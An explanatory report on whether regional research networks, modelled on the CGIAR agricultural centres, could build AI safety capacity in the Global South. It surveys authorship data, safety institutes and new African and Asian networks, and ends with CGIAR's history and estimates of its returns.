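# Can regional research networks build AI safety capacity in the Global South?

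## What AI safety capacity means and where it is concentrated

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. AI safety capacity consists of the specialists this work needs, organisations that employ them, computers to run tests on, and permission to examine the systems. Most of it is in a few rich countries and China, although governments and companies across Africa, Asia and Latin America now use AI in hospitals, schools and welfare offices. One proposal for spreading it is a regional research network, in which centres in several countries share money, training and methods, much as CGIAR's agricultural research centres have done since 1971.

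### Terms

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit defined AI safety narrowly. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises their definition as research on evaluating, preventing and mitigating risks from advanced AI systems, meaning those at or beyond the state of the art. These risks range from deepfakes to bioterrorism. Other people apply the term to less advanced systems as well, and usage differs on whether it includes ethics and bias. A definition limited to the most advanced systems excludes much of the documented harm in the Global South, which comes from fairly ordinary software, such as a model that ranks families for a welfare agency.

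An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as an assessment of a system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts. A tester might ask a chatbot several hundred questions about pathogens and score the answers, or compare a hospital program's error rates across groups of patients. An audit is narrower. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reserves the word for an independent, documented assessment of one system that is in use or close to it.

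An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that researches the risks of advanced AI, tests models and writes guidance. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, and according to the OECD (2026) it served as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

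"Global South" usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Writers differ on which countries to include, which changes the count of who is represented.

### Trained people

AI safety capacity consists of trained people, lasting institutions, computing power and access to models. Each is of limited use without the others. Trained evaluators change field or emigrate if no one employs them, and even a well-staffed institute has to rely on what others write about a model it cannot access.

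Few figures exist on where safety researchers live, so authorship of papers has to serve as a proxy. The Emerging Technology Observatory's data page *AI safety* counts, for each country, the articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an organisation there.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 30% |
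| China | 6,772 | 12% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 2% |
| Singapore | outside the top ten | – | 3% |

China belongs with the United States for this purpose because it hosts leading AI companies, although some writers place it in the Global South. Excluding China, India is the only lower- or middle-income country in the top ten on either measure. No African or Latin American country appears. India's output grew by 1,481% over the period, but only about 4% of its articles reached the most-cited group, compared with 14% of American articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines that group as the top tenth of each year's articles, so the newness of the Indian papers does not explain the gap. However, citations depend on reputation and contacts as well as quality.

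ETO defines safety very broadly, finds articles with a machine-learning classifier, and includes only those with English titles and abstracts. The language requirement excludes work published wholly in Spanish, Portuguese or French, so the table probably understates research from Latin America and francophone Africa.

Estimates of full-time staff suggest a much smaller field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical safety worldwide and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The author checked organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the historical figures and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. Even twice as many people could hardly have written tens of thousands of articles, so the two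 sources are measuring different fields. The staff estimate is not broken down by country.

Research on bias is just as concentrated, though one might expect local knowledge to matter most there. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States accounted for 48.7% of first-authored papers in a collection spanning 52 countries, with South Asia, Africa and Latin America well behind.

### Lasting institutions

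The US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026), the British institute's account of the July 2026 meeting, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

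How many of the ten members belong to the Global South depends on how the term is defined. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count two, Kenya and Singapore, because they define the Global South by region and include all of Southeast Asia. A definition based on income would exclude Singapore, which is one of the richest countries in the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places it with Switzerland among the leaders in AI researchers per head. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use a definition that combines region with a history of socioeconomic marginalisation and racialisation, and it is arguable whether Singapore meets it. Singapore is poor evidence on whether expertise can develop where money is short, so Kenya is the only relevant member for that question.

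Galdon Clavell and Magaard also give the Network eleven members. The discrepancy probably comes from its founding document, the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy signed it, but as CSIS reported, the US government then named Kenya as the final member in their place.

Network membership does not reliably show which countries have an institute. Kenya had not announced one when it joined. India and Brazil are outside the Network, but All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* places both in a second wave of countries setting up such bodies. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute as a hub for the continent. Several African and cross-regional research networks already operate without government status. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its stated purposes include safe AI development,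 but it has no track record yet.

These institutes are small. Galdon Clavell and Magaard give an average budget of $10 million and staffs of a few dozen people. The American institute started with $10 million, according to OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024). Britain's is the exception. veda.ng, a personal site that compares the institutes, cites a 2024 CSIS figure of about £50 million a year and reports more than 100 technical staff. Australia has committed A$29.9 million, according to hey.paris' *AISI international comparison*. The $10 million figure is therefore better read as a typical budget than as a true average, and it is old for a field that has grown. It still suggests that a group of middle-income countries could pay for an institute together.

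Accounts differ on how much the Network itself does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls its coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. That seems too strong, since the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting and the members had completed their first guidance for outside evaluators by July 2026. They now share mostly advice on how to measure, which countries outside the Network can read just as easily.

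Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for giving no direction to evaluation in the Global South. They wrongly treat it as the Network's first report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace their mandate to the Bletchley summit, six months before the Network existed, and the writing team has full discretion over the content. Britain's institute does supply part of the secretariat. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the advisory panel, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The panel therefore draws on far more of the Global South than the Network does, though it gives only technical feedback. The criticism of the report's subject matter is better founded, since the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to frontier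 risks and dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered.

### Computing power and access to models

Almost no university can build a frontier model. Okolo and Raji cite a projection that training costs will reach $1 billion by 2027, and note that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Stanford HAI reports that companies now make over 90% of notable models, and nearly all the computing power behind them comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan.

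Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A small team can rent machines, or download an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has made public, and run it on its own hardware. Britain's institute provides its evaluation software, Inspect, for free. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to settle which decision a test should inform, start with light tests, and go deeper only where those give a signal. Computing power still constrains regional teams, but funding can mostly solve that problem.

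Access to developers' models is harder to buy. CSIS reported in 2024 that all the leading developers had promised to work with the American institute on testing, and that OpenAI was negotiating to give it early access to its next model. These commitments were voluntary, and as of early 2026 Britain had no law requiring evaluation either. Even an institute with £50 million a year depends on the developers' consent, and a team in Nairobi or São Paulo has much less to bargain with. Local authorities can also block access to their own systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which matches records about people across government databases in the Indian state of Telangana. Amnesty could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

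### Does location matter?

The best argument that the location of AI safety capacity matters comes from harms that distant testers were not looking for. In 2019 and 2020 the auditing foundation Eticas, which Galdon Clavell founded, examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk of harm. In practice the model detected poverty, and it often scored children unlike any in its training data. Tests of bioweapons knowledge would not have found these problems. In India, academic audits found that commercial face and speech recognition services that did well on Western benchmarks did sharply worse on Indian faces and voices. Such checks are rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, while researchers have documented 234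 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 AI safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many safety papers study the inner workings of a model and name no community at all. Still, papers that never mention a group are unlikely to have measured how AI affects it.

There is also an argument from legitimacy, because the rules for testing AI will affect what companies sell everywhere, and the governments drafting them have their own interests. The American standards agency NIST (2026) wrote that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. This is normal for a government agency, but most of the Global South has no representative in the Network to do the same.

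A few companies, however, decide what to build and release. A team in Nairobi can document a flaw in a new model, but the developer in San Francisco is free to ignore it. The audit evidence also supports the case for location less than it first appears to. Eticas began in Barcelona, so outsiders were able to find the faults in the child-welfare model. They delivered the finished report to the client in March 2020 but could never get it published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the underlying gap is funding, since evaluation skills appear where somebody with leverage demands an evaluation and pays for it. Eticas would gain from such a requirement, but its experience does suggest that training more evaluators does little if no one is required to give them access.

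The objection is strongest for decisions about releasing frontier models. A test of whether a model helps with a pathogen should give much the same answer in Kampala as in London, and the developer decides whether to act on it. The objection is weaker when a ministry or hospital in the region is choosing whether to buy or keep a system. The decision-maker and the relevant population are then local, and a nearby team that speaks the right languages can plausibly change the outcome.

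### What would count as success

The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries is a better model for measuring capacity than counting workshops and trainees, because it scores only arrangements that outsiders can verify from public information. Counts of workshops and trainees would make almost any network look successful. In the assessment, high-income countries scored higher overall, and technical safety and evaluation were among the weaker areas across the sample. But it measures governments' preparations, so a country could score well even while its researchers left.

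Testing whether a research network has built capacity requires tracking people and organisations over time. Two or three years is enough to show that people finished their training. By the fifth year, the share of trainees still doing safety work in the region becomes meaningful. This share is preferably compared with the same figure for applicants the programme narrowly rejected, since some trainees would have entered the field anyway. Judging institutions takes about ten years, long enough for a first large grant to end. That is a long wait when AI changes so much in one year, and a network that produced nothing useful before 2036 would have failed regardless of its staffing.

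The testable question is then whether a regional network could, ten years after its founding and without its first donor, still employ the people it trained, pay for its own computing, obtain access to the systems that matter locally, and publish evaluations that lead a government or company to change a decision.

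## The regional AI safety networks that already exist

At least five bodies in Africa and Asia started work on AI safety, or announced that they would, between January 2025 and February 2026. All are too young for a ten-year test. Their launch announcements are much easier to find than their results, so it helps to ask about each body who belongs to it, which institution is responsible for it, how many people it employs and what it has produced.

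| Body | Began | Members | Host | Latest reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Indian research institutions and companies | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Eight responsible-AI projects (March 2026) |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | September 2025 | Two lead institutions and several partner networks | University of Cape Town | A register of gender-related AI harms, in progress (2026) |
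| ASEAN AI Safety Network | October 2025 | Southeast Asian governments | Secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur | Ministers' endorsement (January 2026) |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | February 2026 | Fifteen organisations | No legal entity announced | Plan for a safety report (May 2026) |
| Asia AI4D Observatory | February 2026 | Four organisations | LIRNEasia, a think tank, leads | Launch |

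### AI4D and the African Hub

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office jointly fund AI for Development (AI4D), which supports AI laboratories at public universities. Twelve of these are in sub-Saharan Africa, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, and the newest of the twelve is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. At the Hub's launch, an IDRC vice-president gave the worldwide total as 13.

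The Hub is also the first of the twelve labs to specialise in policy and governance, so AI4D is not a network of twelve AI safety labs. The programme's podcast with five of its lab leaders covered subjects including agriculture, health, education and language. These labs could still be useful to safety researchers, because a team that has built a tool for farmers or nurses knows its users and has data in their languages. An outside evaluator would have to gather that data from scratch.

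The University of Cape Town hosts the Hub and leads it jointly with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. They launched it on 28 September 2025. Julius (2025), in *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, reports a three-year plan covering research, capacity strengthening and policy influence, with support from existing African networks such as Masakhane, which works on language technology, and Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together machine-learning researchers.

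None of the launch announcements gives staff numbers, and both leaders have other jobs. Jonathan Shock was interim director of the university's AI Initiative at the time of the launch, and Rachel Adams is chief executive of the Global Center on AI Governance. The *GCG Annual Report* (2026) puts the Center's whole team at 13. These people also run an observatory on responsible AI in Africa, a global index and several university courses, so probably only a few work on safety at any one time.

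AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) divides the Hub's subject into safety, meaning technical work to make systems reliable, and security, meaning defence against deliberate attacks. By early 2026, researchers were mainly meeting community organisations in what they call learning circles, and using the discussions to build a taxonomy and a register of the harms that AI causes women and girls. Evaluators could use such a register to decide what to look for. But this work is quite different from the technical programme, and the Global Center on AI Governance describes no test of an AI system in its account of the Hub's first months.

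The Center's best evidence of capacity is a different project, the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI. More than 1,000 people answered an open call for researchers and reviewers. The Center assembled a network of over 150, trained them in September 2025, and collected more than 100,000 data points on how countries govern AI. An organisation in the region can evidently recruit and manage a large research team. But the index measures what governments and other institutions do, and someone who can document a country's AI policy can't necessarily test a model.

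### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. She argued that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil-society groups close to where people use AI could find risks that laboratory tests miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) contains a transcript of the event.

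The Global Center on AI Governance, one of five founding partners, lists fifteen members and describes them as coming from Africa, India and Latin America. That is only roughly right:

- Four are Indian: Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the data organisation Karya, and GxD Hub, which works on gender and technology.
- Three are African: the Center itself, the Masakhane African Languages Hub and the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative.
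- Two are Latin American: ITS Rio in Brazil and Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights group that began in Chile.
- The Khazanah Research Institute is Malaysian.
- Five are Northern or international. Cognizant AI Lab belongs to an American IT company. The Collective Intelligence Project and roost are American non-profits, the International Innovation Corps is a University of Chicago programme that works largely in India, and AI Commons is an international non-profit.

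A third of the members come from outside the region, which is not necessarily a weakness. The Collective Intelligence Project has some of the most relevant testing experience in the network, having already worked with Karya and Microsoft Research on Samiksha, a set of evaluations that communities in India helped to design. Cognizant may have a conflict of interest, because it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and the network intends to assess deployments. Nevertheless, its chief responsible AI officer, Amir Banifatemi, said at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe," the bluntest explanation any speaker gave for why companies neglect AI safety.

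Digital Futures Lab makes announcements on the network's behalf. At the launch, Aneja mentioned a steering committee, a scientific council and planned regional hubs, but no separate legal entity or staff. Presumably the members' own employees do the work alongside their other projects. She also said India's AI safety institute would sit on the steering committee. This gives the network a connection to government, though it could make it more awkward to publish criticism of Indian public systems.

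Aneja promised five projects within the first year. The Collective Intelligence Project and Karya would help build benchmarks, or standard test sets, for AI in several languages. GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance would develop a taxonomy of gender harms for a database of incidents. ITS Rio would work on evaluation methods, using effects on labour markets as the test case. Aneja named no partner for the other two projects, which were guidance for public procurement and an evaluation of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers. The procurement guidance may have the most direct effect, since a ministry about to buy a system can demand evidence from the seller.

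By May 2026 the network had made a submission to the United Nations and announced one more project. According to Digital Futures Lab's newsletter, *Issue #32* (2026), the project is a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by the language-technology researchers Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate. It is meant to cover how AI is spreading, which harms depend on local context, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, had suggested such a report at the network's launch. The members aim to finish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. The newsletter reports no results from the original five projects. Three months after the launch is too soon to expect any, but there should be a benchmark or a completed evaluation to examine by the end of the first year, in February 2027.

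### Government institutes

Thigo represents Kenya in the International Network, where membership has given the country a say in discussions more than the capacity to do research. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* draws on the first edition of the Global Index, whose researchers found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only one with evidence of all three kinds they looked for: government frameworks, government actions and work by others. The government framework was a passage in Kenya's Digital Masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safe systems. The index covers November 2021 to November 2023, so it misses later work, but Kenya was still writing its AI policy in July 2026. Orembo (2026) wrote *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* as a member of the technical committee developing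 that policy.

Membership has not solved the problem of access either. Thigo said at the February launch that many of his colleagues who evaluate models do so from the outside. He also listed computing power and skill in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) among the main gaps.

The Indian government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, incubates the institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model in which universities, research institutes and companies join the institute to take on projects. Under a later call for partners, IndiaAI requires each partner to set up a dedicated cell. The central institute allocates work to these cells, so its capacity is spread across the partner organisations.

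This arrangement lets India use specialists where they already are, which is quicker than hiring new staff. It also makes the institute's size hard to judge from outside, because a cell might be a full research team or a professor with two students. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, counted eight responsible-AI projects in March, and ten themes for tools and frameworks. These counts suggest activity but give little information about what the projects have found. In February, Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, listed the countries of the Global South with an institute that could join international discussions. He named Kenya, then added India with the qualification "I presume".

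Southeast Asian governments chose to begin with a secretariat. At their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and had made the network one of its priority economic deliverables, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). That partly explains the speed of the agreement, because a chair needs something to announce by the end of its year, while the work of staffing the network falls in later years.

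The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network expected launch 2026* anticipated a headquarters in Malaysia early in 2026, with a dedicated secretariat under a council of senior officials. The region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January, but The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) still described the secretariat as planned. At that point the network had a location and a governance plan, but no reported staff or research. It may not need laboratories, because its main tasks, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, are to pool expertise and guide policy for existing ASEAN committees. If it arranges tests, Singapore would probably carry out many of them, since it already has an institute.

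Latin America appears to have no comparable regional body. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi includes Brazil in its mapping of "existing and upcoming" institutes, a category that covers both working laboratories and plans. The Centre also warns that countries now setting up institutes may be unable to copy the earlier ones, because they have fewer resources and face different risks. For now, Latin America takes part in cross-regional safety work mostly through civil-society groups such as ITS Rio and Derechos Digitales.

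### One African institute or many local teams

Researchers from more than a dozen institutions wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* in 2025, before the Hub opened. They included both of the Hub's leaders and an IDRC employee. They observed that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute and proposed a continental one. It would test models developed in Africa, study the risks there, and form local task teams on problems such as misinformation. It would also help regulators, represent African priorities abroad, and try to secure enough computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models. The paper does not specify the institute's host country, staff size or cost.

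The shortage of computing power is the best reason to concentrate the work in one institute. The paper cites estimates that Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres. One institute could rent machines for everyone, and a developer is more likely to negotiate access with one continental body than with dozens of small teams. People are scarce as well. The index recorded no safety activity in 30 of the 41 countries, and most of those could hardly staff a centre of their own.

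Language differences, however, are a reason to test locally. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, said at the February launch that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane was working on 50. Even Swahili, which has plenty of data by African standards, differs between Nairobi and Mombasa. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi, where a pregnant woman reports that her waters have broken in words that translate literally as having thrown away water. A health chatbot tested in English could miss the emergency, and a tester in another country would be unlikely to think of that phrase. At the same event, Thigo asked for regional nodes, arguing that Africa is 54 countries.

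The proposal does leave room for local teams, since the institute would work with a network of scholars and practitioners across the continent. A sensible division would put computing power and negotiations with developers in one place and spread language and field testing over many. India's institute is organised roughly this way, but IndiaAI can assign work to its cells because it is a government programme that selects them. Nobody in the Global South Network has such authority over its members, and an African institute would have it only if governments or the African Union granted it.

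The Hub does not yet fill this role. The Canadian and British governments fund it, and its plan runs for three years. AI4D ties its work to a principle in the African Union's AI strategy, which had Adams as a lead drafter, but that is not a mandate from the Union. The Hub is better seen as a possible first node that an institute could later absorb or work with.

### Too many networks?

Ravindran, whose centre is a founding partner of the Global South Network, said at the network's launch that "there is just too many of these initiatives". He mentioned a network in Africa, another in China that "none of us seem to have heard about", the Global South Network itself, and a United Nations initiative to connect capacity-building institutes. He worried that each would go after its own small share of the money, and asked how many networks a funder such as the Gates Foundation would want to support.

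His list was incomplete. The Asia AI4D Observatory, which has the same two government funders as the African Hub, started the same month. *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026) describes it as a three-year project by four organisations to produce evidence and inform policy across South and Southeast Asia. The summit also produced a Trusted AI Commons, a repository of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) lists it among several voluntary initiatives. An Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, with officials from seven countries, held a closed meeting there. Its secretariat is the Global Center on AI Governance.

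In a July opinion article, *Global South Pushes Digital Sovereignty via WAICO*, Khalid (2026) welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way for countries to gain computing power under their own control. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, also from July, reports a joint statement by two coalitions with 45 and 26 member organisations. The coalitions campaign on AI governance and do not compete with a testing laboratory, although they may approach the same funders.

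The clearest duplication is in the networks' work. The African Hub and the Global South Network are each preparing a taxonomy of gender harms, and the Global Center on AI Governance is a partner in both. The two networks could reasonably share one taxonomy, but it should then count as one result. Work on benchmarks for African languages also overlaps. The African Agenda calls for benchmarks in at least 25 languages, the Global South Network has its multilingual project, and Masakhane planned its own benchmarking effort for 2026. Chair offered Masakhane's effort as a contribution to the wider work, which is the kind of coordination Ravindran was asking for.

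The networks also share members. Masakhane is a partner of the Hub and a member of the Global South Network, to which Derechos Digitales also belongs. According to IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South*, Derechos Digitales is also a member of the Global Digital Justice Forum, as is EngageMedia, one of the four organisations in the Asia observatory. The number of networks therefore overstates the number of teams doing the work. Shared members can prevent some duplication by telling each group what the other is doing. But every network also adds meetings and reports, which take up much of a small organisation's time. The Center's team of 13 gave more than 70 talks at AI policy events in a year.

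Funders had noticed the problem of duplicated work before Ravindran spoke. IDRC and its partners announced an AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact in Cape Town in late 2025, and one of its tasks is to track who is working on what so that projects do not repeat each other. Ravindran proposed choosing problems that people can solve only by working across borders and leaving the rest to national teams. The multilingual benchmarks would meet that standard if the partners use them to compare how the same model behaves in Hindi, Swahili and Portuguese. Procurement guidance would be a weaker fit because each government buys under its own law.

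## How CGIAR works and what its research returned

CGIAR grew out of the kind of problem Ravindran had in mind, which many countries shared and few could solve alone. In the 1960s, governments in Asia and Latin America needed more wheat and rice for fast-growing populations, but few had a large breeding programme for food crops. International centres responded by breeding new varieties and sharing them with national research stations. Economists have studied CGIAR's results in unusual detail, which makes it the best-documented precedent for a research network in the Global South.

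### Origins

The Rockefeller Foundation set up a wheat-breeding programme in Mexico in 1943, and the plant scientist Norman Borlaug later led it. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford Foundations backed a new International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines. The Mexican programme became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in 1966, and centres for tropical agriculture in Nigeria and Colombia followed a year later.

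Four centres soon cost more than the two foundations wanted to pay. Each foundation limited itself to $750,000 per centre for 1968 and began looking for other donors, according to an account by Warren Baum, a former CGIAR chair, reprinted in Alston, Pardey and Rao's *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (2020). In April 1969 the Rockefeller Foundation invited the heads of aid agencies and development banks to its villa at Bellagio. Lucas Mueller describes this meeting and the six that followed in *Science as Development* (2024), Curry and Lorek's edited history of CGIAR. The participants at first discussed trade, markets and unemployment as well as seeds. By the second meeting, in February 1970, they were concentrating on new technology for the crops and regions that the early successes had missed.

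The World Bank and two United Nations agencies sponsored the resulting body, the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, in 1971. A committee of scientists advised its donors on which problems to fund. In *Introduction*, Curry and Lorek (2024) count four centres at the founding, 13 in 1983 and 18 a decade later. After several mergers there are now 15. According to the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), the centres' combined budget was about $1 billion in 2024, less than 1% of what the world spends on agricultural research.

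Historians stress that the donors had Cold War motives. In March 1968 William Gaud, who ran the American aid agency, called Asia's record harvests a "Green Revolution" and contrasted them with the "violent Red Revolutions" of the Soviets. American officials hoped that well-fed peasants would be less interested in communism. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) think it was probably no coincidence that the United States supported rice research while it was being drawn into war in Indochina. Host governments also had their own aims. Indira Gandhi's government wanted a centre for dryland crops in India, and could accept one despite strong anti-American feeling at the time because the centre was formally international.

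Fear of famine and unrest helps explain why attention went first to Asia and why Africa became a major priority only much later.

### How a new variety reached farmers

Rice shows how a centre and its partner countries divided the work:

1. IRRI's breeders collected traditional varieties from many countries and crossed them. In the early years they averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year, while India's whole national rice programme had been making a few dozen.
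2. They grew the offspring for several generations and kept the best plants. They were looking for semi-dwarf rice, which puts more of its energy into grain and has short, stiff stems that stay upright under heavy fertilizer.
3. The centre sent sets of promising seed, called nurseries, to national research stations in other countries.
4. Scientists at the stations planted the seed in their own soil and climate, recorded how it did and shared the results.
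5. Each country could release a variety to its farmers without paying for it, or cross it with local plants to make a better one.
6. Breeders used what they had learned to choose parents for the next round, and added traits such as resistance to local pests and diseases.

IRRI made its first successful crosses in 1962, and national programmes received the resulting varieties in 1965. Wheat spread just as quickly. Borlaug took Mexican seed to India in 1963, and India released two semi-dwarf varieties in 1965. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1978 it covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat area. This speed depended on earlier work. Breeders in Japan had been improving rice for decades, and the wheat programme in Mexico was 22 years old when India released its first varieties.

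Later rounds of local breeding mattered at least as much as the first seeds. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) cites a study of India which concluded that the first semi-dwarf rice would have suited only about 35% of the country's irrigated and rainfed rice land. Later generations, with added resistance to pests and diseases, raised adoption to more than 80%.

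This division of labour suited rice and wheat. Crossing plants on a large scale requires a big seed collection and specialist staff, so it is cheaper to do in one place, but testing has to happen where farmers will grow the crop. Much of the land was irrigated and fairly uniform, so one good variety could succeed in many countries. Because seed reproduces, farmers could save it and sell or give it to their neighbours, even where the government was weak. A new variety was therefore an international public good, meaning that any country could use it without leaving less for others.

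Maize was much less suitable for worldwide testing, as Derek Byerlee and Greg Edmeades explain in Curry and Lorek's *Science in the System* (2024). Farmers in the tropics grew it without irrigation, at many altitudes and for many kinds of food, and a variety that did well in one valley often failed in the next. Scientists on a project that began in the Mexican highlands in 1967 could not find an improved variety that beat the ones local farmers had developed, despite more than two decades of maize research in the country. CIMMYT built a worldwide testing network anyway and sent 28 maize populations to dozens of sites. Results from both hemispheres took two years to arrive, and many national programmes could not run precise trials. The network gave national scientists access to a wide range of new plants, but Byerlee and Edmeades judge it an inefficient way to improve the crop.

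### Estimates of the return

Any estimate of CGIAR's value depends on a guess at what would have happened without it, and researchers have made that guess in quite different ways.

In a study that a CGIAR advisory panel commissioned, Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 variety releases in 11 food crops from 1965 to 1998. Breeders at the international centres had made the original cross for 36% of them. Another 22% came from national programmes but had at least one ancestor from a centre. These are large shares, since the centres employed only about 3% of the maize researchers and 4% of the wheat researchers in developing countries. But several countries often released the same centre variety, and when each variety is counted only once, the centres' share of crosses falls to between 20 and 25%.

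To estimate the effect on food supplies, they used a model of world agricultural markets with 18 commodities and 37 countries or groups of countries. They first simulated a history without any of the gains from plant breeding in developing countries. In that simulation, food crop prices in 1999 were 35 to 66% higher than in reality, and the share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished was six to eight percentage points higher. Farmers in rich countries would have grown and exported more, which limited these effects.

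They then restored the national programmes but left out the international centres, assuming that national breeders would have compensated by producing 25 to 50% more varieties than they really did. The resulting Green Revolution was about 60% as large as the actual one, which suggests that the centres were responsible for roughly 40% of the gains. This figure is more useful than the total for planning a new network because it allows for what countries would have done alone. However, it depends heavily on the assumed response of the national programmes, which nobody can check.

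Alston and colleagues collected 363 published estimates of the return on CGIAR research from 115 studies and converted as many as they could to a common benefit-cost ratio. The median was 9.5 among the 203 estimates they considered comparable and realistic. A regression that allowed for differences between the studies gave a ratio of about 10 for both CGIAR and national research. A dollar spent on research therefore returned about ten dollars in benefits, after discounting for the delay before farmers and consumers received them. The SoAR Foundation, which advocates for agricultural research, paid for the report, but Alston and colleagues openly discuss the weaknesses of the evidence and suspect that the published studies tend to overstate returns.

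Averages like these can mislead if researchers mostly study successes. To check for this, Alston and colleagues added up the benefits from nine large studies of successful crops, $1,783 billion, and compared them with everything the centres spent from 1960 to 2010, about $60 billion. That spending includes the cost of research that failed. The result depends on how much of the benefit is credited to the centres.

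| Share of benefits credited to the centres | Benefit per dollar, counting the costs of all centres | Benefit per dollar, counting only the six centres in the nine studies |
|---|---|---|
| All | $29.90 | $40.10 |
| Half | $14.90 | $20.00 |
| One quarter | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| One thirty-second | $0.90 | $1.30 |

Alston and colleagues prefer to credit the centres with a quarter of the benefits. They assign half to causes other than public research, such as fertilizer, and divide the rest equally between the centres and national systems. Equal division is common in this literature, but they admit that it is hard to justify when national systems outspend CGIAR by 15 to 1. The last row of the table uses their figures but divides the research half in proportion to spending, a calculation they do not make. Under that division, the centres barely covered their costs.

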